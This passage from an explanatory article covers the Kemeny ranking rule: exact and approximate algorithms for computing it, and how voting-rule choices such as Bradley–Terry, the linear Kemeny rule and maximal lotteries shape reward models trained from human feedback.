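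This test solves the running example. If b is above a, moving a to just above b gains 3 and loses at most 1, because only c can stand between them and c beats a by one vote. If c is above b, moving c to just below b gains 9 and again loses at most 1. The ranking must therefore be a, b, c, which puts a above c even though a majority prefers c to a.

Phung and Hamel tested their method on a laptop, allowing 300 seconds of solving time per profile. They generated 2,400 profiles of 100 options from the Mallows model, and the method solved all but four in time. Each of those four had only five voters, whose rankings were almost random. The method also solved all but four of more than 5,300 profiles, with 20 to about 1,000 options each, from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. On the noisiest PrefLib profiles with 121 to 160 options, it took two seconds on average, compared with about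 27 seconds for a commercial solver.

### Approximate methods

A simple approximation is to pick the voter's ranking that has the fewest disagreements with all the voters. Its total is never more than twice the minimum. To see why, let $r^*$ be a Kemeny ranking with total distance $D^*$ from the $n$ voters. The voter closest to $r^*$, with ranking $r_j$, is at most the average distance $D^*/n$ away. A direct route is never longer than a detour through $r^*$, so

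$$D(r_j)\le\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d(r_j,r^*)+d(r^*,r_i)\big)\le n\cdot\frac{D^*}{n}+D^*=2D^*.$$

The total can come close to this limit. Suppose ten voters rank 20 options, and each voter swaps a different pair of neighbours in an otherwise shared order. The shared order has ten disagreements, but each voter's own ranking has 18.

Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman published a randomized method in 2005. It picks an option at random as the pivot, puts the options that beat the pivot above it and the rest below, and repeats this within each part. On the 13 voters, starting with pivot a, b or c gives the rankings c a b, a b c and b c a, which have 22, 14 and 16 disagreements. The average is about 17.3, or 24% above the minimum. In general, the expected total is at most twice the minimum, and taking the better of this result and the best of the voters' own rankings lowers the bound to 11/7,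 or about 1.57.

In 2007, Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy gave a *polynomial-time approximation scheme* for the problem. For any fixed margin of error, such as 1%, it finds a ranking within that margin of the minimum in polynomial time. But the running time grows so steeply as the margin shrinks that the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

This does not contradict the hardness proof, because the translation from feedback arc set adds a large constant to every ranking's total. A 1% error in the total can therefore correspond to a large error in the number of reversed arrows. For the same reason, a guarantee about the total can be very weak. In the running example, a guarantee of at most twice the minimum rules out no ranking, because the minimum is 14 disagreements and even the worst ranking, c b a, has only 25.

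Measured results are much better than the guarantees. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) describes a method that divides the options into blocks, solves blocks of up to 16 options exactly, and leaves larger blocks in random order. On generated profiles with 40 or 50 options, the average total was less than 0.5% above the minimum for every variant of the method and number of voters. One variant found a Kemeny ranking for all 100 profiles with 50 options and 20 voters, but for only 26 of 100 with five voters.

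A nearly minimal total does not guarantee the right winner, because rankings with almost the same total can start with different options. Some fast methods do always put a Condorcet winner first. One is the *Copeland method*, which orders options by how many others they beat. According to Phung and Hamel, its total is at most four times the minimum. For the 13 voters, it leaves all the options tied, because each beats exactly one other.

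### What hardness means for real votes

NP-hardness means that no fast method is likely to work for every profile as the number of options grows. A particular vote may still be easy to solve, and a computer can solve a vote on a handful of options by trying every ranking. In AI training, the difficulty therefore depends more on how many responses people rank at once than on how many people rank them. The profiles in the proofs are also very different from those in elections. For a graph with only ten points, Peters's construction produces more than 878 million options.

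Agreement among voters makes the problem easier. Madarasi uses the fact that majorities cannot form a cycle if more than two thirds of the voters support each one. Each voter can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so the three together have at most two votes per voter. The 13 voters reach this limit exactly, with 26 votes. Majorities above two thirds would exceed it, so they must form a ranking, which is the Kemeny ranking. Madarasi proved that any lower requirement leaves the problem NP-hard for a fixed number of three or more voters. With four voters, for example, the problem is easy if at least three agree on every pair, but hard if some pairs may split evenly.

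The problem is not always hard when preferences contain cycles. *Close and Sort* (2026) gives an exact method, based on sorting, for a class of cyclic preferences determined by two numbers per option.

The profiles that remain difficult in practice have many options and few voters, and those voters barely agree. If the votes are evidence about a true ranking, finding the exact minimum matters least in these cases. In the Mallows model with θ = 0.98, the value used for the four generated profiles that were not solved in time, the votes are only 2% less likely under a ranking with one more disagreement. But in an election, a single disagreement can decide who wins, so an approximate answer may not be acceptable.

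## The rule as a way to combine human feedback for AI

After a language model's initial training, developers usually adjust it with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Human raters see a prompt and two responses, and pick the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores any response. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

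The reward model's scores rank the responses, so training the model applies a voting rule to the raters' preferences, even if the developers never chose one.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

Most reward models rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that a rater prefers response x to response y depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}.$$

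Training looks for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable, which means minimizing

$$\sum_{x\neq y}N(x,y)\,\ln\!\left(1+e^{\,r(y)-r(x)}\right).$$

Each rater who prefers x to y adds a penalty of about 0.13 if x scores two points more than y, 0.69 if they score the same, and 2.13 if x scores two points less. The Kemeny rule also minimizes the sum of penalties, but it uses a simpler penalty of 0 if x scores higher and 1 if y does, however large the gap.

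This difference can change the winner. If every pair has the same number of comparisons and each response can have any score, Bradley–Terry ranks the responses by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best-fitting scores, each response's expected number of wins equals its actual number of wins, which is its Borda count. The expected number rises with a response's score, so responses with higher Borda counts have higher scores.

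With c's score set to 0, the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit the 13 voters' preferences are about 0.53 for a and 0.74 for b. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks b first, while the Kemeny rule ranks a first. The fitted model predicts that 55% of voters prefer b to a, but only 38% do.

The final training step can magnify such an error. An idealized version of this step multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where a larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model. If a and b start out equally likely and β is 10, b ends up about eight times as likely as a, even though eight of the 13 voters prefer a.

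### When scores depend on features

In practice, a reward model must score responses that no rater has seen, so it computes scores from features of the responses and cannot give each one whatever score fits best. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features and training chooses the weights. This matches reward models in which developers train only a final layer on features from an existing language model.

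Linear reward functions can produce only some rankings. For example, a response whose features are halfway between those of two others can never rank above both. Ge and colleagues assume that a linear function can produce each voter's ranking, and they test rules against two requirements. *Pareto optimality* means that if every voter ranks x above y, so does the result. *Pairwise majority consistency* means that if the majority preferences on all pairs form a ranking that a linear function can produce, the rule returns that ranking.

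Bradley–Terry satisfies Pareto optimality when scores are free, because the Borda count does. With linear scores, it violates both requirements. Ge and colleagues proved that the same is true for practically any convex penalty, meaning one whose slope never falls as the gap grows.

The counterexample starts with three responses, each with two features: a is (2, 1), b is (1, 1) and c is (0, 0). Two thirds of the voters give the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 3, so they rank the responses a, b, c. The remaining third dislike the first feature and ignore the second, so they rank them c, b, a. Every pair splits 2 to 1, so the Bradley–Terry fit places b's score exactly halfway between those of a and c, which is possible only if the second feature has a weight of 0.

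We now add a near copy of each response. The copies of a and b have slightly less of the first feature. The copy of c has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second, say (−0.01, 0.005). All voters prefer this copy to c, the majority because it has more of the second feature and the minority because it has less of the first. But the copies hardly change the fitted weights, which are still positive for the first feature and close to zero for the second, so the copy scores below c. This violates Pareto optimality, and it also violates pairwise majority consistency because two thirds of the voters share a ranking that places the copy above c.

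### The linear Kemeny rule

A penalty of 0 or 1 is not convex, so the theorem does not cover the Kemeny rule. Ge and colleagues define the *linear Kemeny rule*, which returns the ranking with the fewest disagreements among those that a linear reward function can produce. It satisfies pairwise majority consistency and separability (their name for consistency) for the same reasons as the ordinary rule.

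However, the linear Kemeny rule violates Pareto optimality. The counterexample has six voters and 20 responses, divided into one pair and six groups of three. Every voter ranks the seven groups in the same order. Under a linear reward function, the order within each group depends on two of seven weights. Responses 1 and 2 are in numerical order if the first weight exceeds the second, responses 3, 4 and 5 are in order if the second exceeds the third, and so on. The last group is in order if the seventh weight exceeds the first. These seven conditions form a cycle, so the weights cannot satisfy them all, and every linear reward function must reverse at least one group.

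All six voters rank response 1 above response 2, and each of them reverses a different group of three. The linear Kemeny rule has two kinds of candidate to compare:

- If it reverses only responses 1 and 2, it contradicts all six voters on that pair and one voter on three pairs in each of the other six groups. The total is 6 + 18 = 24.
- If it follows one of the voters, it contradicts the five others on the three pairs in that voter's reversed group, and one voter on three pairs in each of five more groups. The total is 15 + 15 = 30.

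The rule therefore puts response 2 first, although all six voters put response 1 first. The ordinary Kemeny rule cannot do this, because swapping the two responses would remove six disagreements. Here, the swap gives a ranking that no linear reward function can produce. The guarantee that a Condorcet winner comes first fails for the same reason.

Considering only rankings that respect every unanimous preference would fix this, but the rule would no longer be consistent. Under this constraint, the six voters' own rankings tie at 30 disagreements. Suppose a tie-break selects the one that reverses responses 3, 4 and 5. Three more voters then join, two with that same ranking and one who reverses only responses 1 and 2. Taken alone, these three also get the ranking that reverses 3, 4 and 5, with four disagreements. In the merged group, the preference for response 1 over response 2 is no longer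 unanimous, so the constraint allows rankings that reverse them. Reversing only those two gives 32 disagreements, compared with 34 for the ranking both groups chose, so the nine voters get a ranking that neither group chose.

Ge and colleagues prefer a rule based on the Copeland method. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that a linear function can place there without violating a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that wins the most majority contests. This rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency and is fast to compute, but it is not consistent. All these counterexamples show that a failure is possible, but they don't show that it is common.

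### Larger reward models and balanced data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that a more flexible reward model does not necessarily avoid these failures when training minimizes a convex loss. For polynomial reward functions of any fixed degree, they constructed responses and three voters for which Pareto optimality fails. They did the same for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the parameters. A larger model may avoid the failure in a particular counterexample, but a larger counterexample exists for that model too.

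A large group of raters is rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy focus more on training that uses a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, as the voters. A response that is better on every principle should score higher.

One explanation for the failure of Pareto optimality is that large weights increase the training loss when voters disagree, so training can spread only a limited amount of weight over the features. Frequent comparisons, and comparisons between very different responses, have the most influence on how that weight is distributed. A unanimous preference between two similar responses may have almost no influence. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that linear reward functions satisfy Pareto optimality again if the comparisons all have the same length and evenly cover all directions in the space of features. Developers can rescale the lengths, but covering the directions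 evenly may require new data.

Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with perfectly balanced data. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether this failure is a defect, because satisfying the requirement makes the result jump from one group's preferences to another's as soon as the second group becomes a majority. Their theorems are about convex losses, so they do not show how the linear Kemeny rule would behave with larger models or balanced data.

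More detailed features can also expose more majority cycles, which no single score can fit, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows. When a reward model's features do not distinguish two responses, it gives them the same score, which hides any cycle involving both. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Better features therefore do not remove the need to decide how to break cycles.

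### Fitting is harder than ranking

Computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard in general, but it is easy for a handful of responses to one prompt, so computation is not the main obstacle to using the rule for AI feedback. Some projects already have a step where the rule would fit. For example, *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes merging several raters' opinions into one consensus before training a preference model.

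The hard part is finding a reward function that also works for new responses. Training normally changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. With a penalty of 0 or 1, a small step usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the loss stays the same and doesn't indicate how to change the weights.

Restricting the problem to linear functions reduces the number of rankings to check. For each pair of responses, a flat boundary separates the weights that favour one from those that favour the other. With m responses and d features, these boundaries divide the space of weights into at most $m^{O(d)}$ regions, each with its own ranking. For 20 responses and two features, there are 190 boundaries and at most 380 rankings, compared with 2.4 billion billion without the restriction. But reward models typically use thousands of features, which makes the bound too large to be useful. If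 every response has a feature of its own, a linear function can produce any ranking, so the linear problem is NP-hard too.

Developers could instead compute a Kemeny ranking for each prompt and train an ordinary reward model on these rankings. But if no single reward function can fit them all, the convex loss again determines which preferences the model violates.

### Mistakes and differences in values

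How much the choice of rule matters depends on why raters disagree. If they are judging something with a right answer, such as whether a summary is accurate, the likelihood argument for the Kemeny rule applies. But Bradley–Terry is also a maximum-likelihood method, with a different model of error. Condorcet assumed that every pair is equally hard to judge, while Bradley–Terry assumes that responses of similar quality are harder to tell apart, which is often more realistic. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, then with enough comparisons the majority will favour the higher-scoring response in every pair. Both rules will then return the same ranking, so there is little reason to switch to Kemeny.

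Ge and colleagues argue that people can also disagree legitimately about how an AI system should behave, because they have different values. In such cases, the rule determines how much influence each group gets.

Suppose 60% of raters rank five responses a b c d e and 40% rank them in reverse. The Kemeny rule returns the majority's ranking, just as it would without the other 40%. So does Bradley–Terry with free scores. The squared Kemeny rule returns a ranking that agrees with the majority on six of the ten pairs and with the minority on four, in proportion to the size of each group. Lederer and colleagues proved that this proportionality holds for any two rankings, up to rounding. They also proved that with many options, the squared rule never returns the exact reverse of a ranking that more than a quarter of the voters submitted.

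This compromise does not produce a single ranking, because 20 rankings are at distance 4 from the majority's and they all tie. One is e a b c d, which puts the minority's favourite first, and another is b c d e a, which puts the majority's favourite last. Each of the five responses comes first in at least one of the 20. A chatbot usually shows one response, so the top of the ranking matters most, but sharing out the pairs does not determine which response goes there.

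Supporters of majority rule can also reply that 60% of raters agree on each of the ten pairs. Whenever the compromise reverses a pair, it overrules those 60% to satisfy the other 40%. Lederer and colleagues accept that following the majority is right in elections and when there is a true ranking to find. A company that must choose one behaviour for all its users is in a position similar to an electorate's. But a reward model is used to settle a huge number of comparisons, and a minority that loses nearly all of them has a stronger complaint than one that loses a single vote. Majority rule is therefore easier to defend for behaviour that must be the same for everyone, such as refusing dangerous requests, than for matters of taste such as tone.

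### Other ways to handle disagreement

The table compares the Kemeny rule with its main rivals on the 13 voters and on the 60/40 split.

| Method | 13 voters | 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with free scores | b a c | a b c d e |
| Kemeny rule | a b c | a b c d e |
| Squared Kemeny rule | a b c | 20 tied rankings |
| Majority-vote labels | a, b and c tie | a b c d e |
| Maximal lottery | a 9/13, c 3/13, b 1/13 | always a |

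Many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this makes Bradley–Terry equivalent to the Copeland method. Keeping only the majority's choice discards the sizes of the majorities, which the Kemeny rule uses to break cycles.

A *maximal lottery* chooses a response at random, with probabilities set so that voters on average prefer its response at least as often as one drawn using any other probabilities. In the example with 13 voters, the Kemeny winner gets the highest probability and the Borda winner the lowest. *Nash learning from human feedback* approaches such a lottery by training a language model against versions of itself, without a reward model. If there is a Condorcet winner, though, the lottery always picks it, so a 60% majority still gets its preferred response every time.

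Proportional methods preserve disagreements among raters that the Kemeny rule has to resolve into a single ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe training a small set of reward models that together reproduce the share of raters who prefer each response in every comparison. The system can then show several responses, use the reward model that best matches the user, or choose a reward model at random. However, answers tailored to each user may reinforce the views that user already holds.

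Language models often phrase the same answer in many ways. As with clones under the Kemeny rule, the number of these near copies can change which answer Bradley–Terry ranks first. Adding exact copies does not affect the result of maximal lotteries, but adding near copies can. A modified Bradley–Terry loss solves the problem by giving less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone must first decide how to measure closeness.

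### Experiments with language models

The linear Kemeny rule and the Copeland variant are purely theoretical proposals, and Ge and colleagues did not aim to outperform existing training methods. Lederer and colleagues simulated the squared Kemeny rule on city rankings and random data, not on feedback for AI.

Researchers have used the Kemeny rule itself to combine several rankings by the same language model, which improves the model's answers to ranking tasks without further training. In *Found in the Middle* (2023), the rule beat another method of merging rankings in eight of ten comparisons, by an average of 0.23 points.

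Wang and colleagues trained language models using an AI judge that compares pairs of answers. Their method asks the judge about each pair eight times and takes the majority verdict. If the verdicts form a cycle, the method fixes the order of each pair in turn, starting with the most lopsided, and skips any verdict that would complete a cycle. This fast approximation may not find the Kemeny ranking. Each answer's reward is then proportional to the number of answers it beats.

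A model that reasons before answering scored 35.8% on a chat benchmark called AlpacaEval2 when its reward was the probability that the larger of two judges preferred its answer. Counting wins instead raised the score to 38.7%, and adding the eight votes and the cycle-breaking step raised it to 40.0%. Wang and colleagues added the votes and the cycle-breaking together, so the results do not show how much breaking cycles helped. A version that compares answers only with a fixed set of reference answers, and needs no cycle-breaking, reached 41.3%. All the votes come from one AI judge, so the method reduces noise in that judge's verdicts but does not test how well the Kemeny rule resolves disagreements between people.
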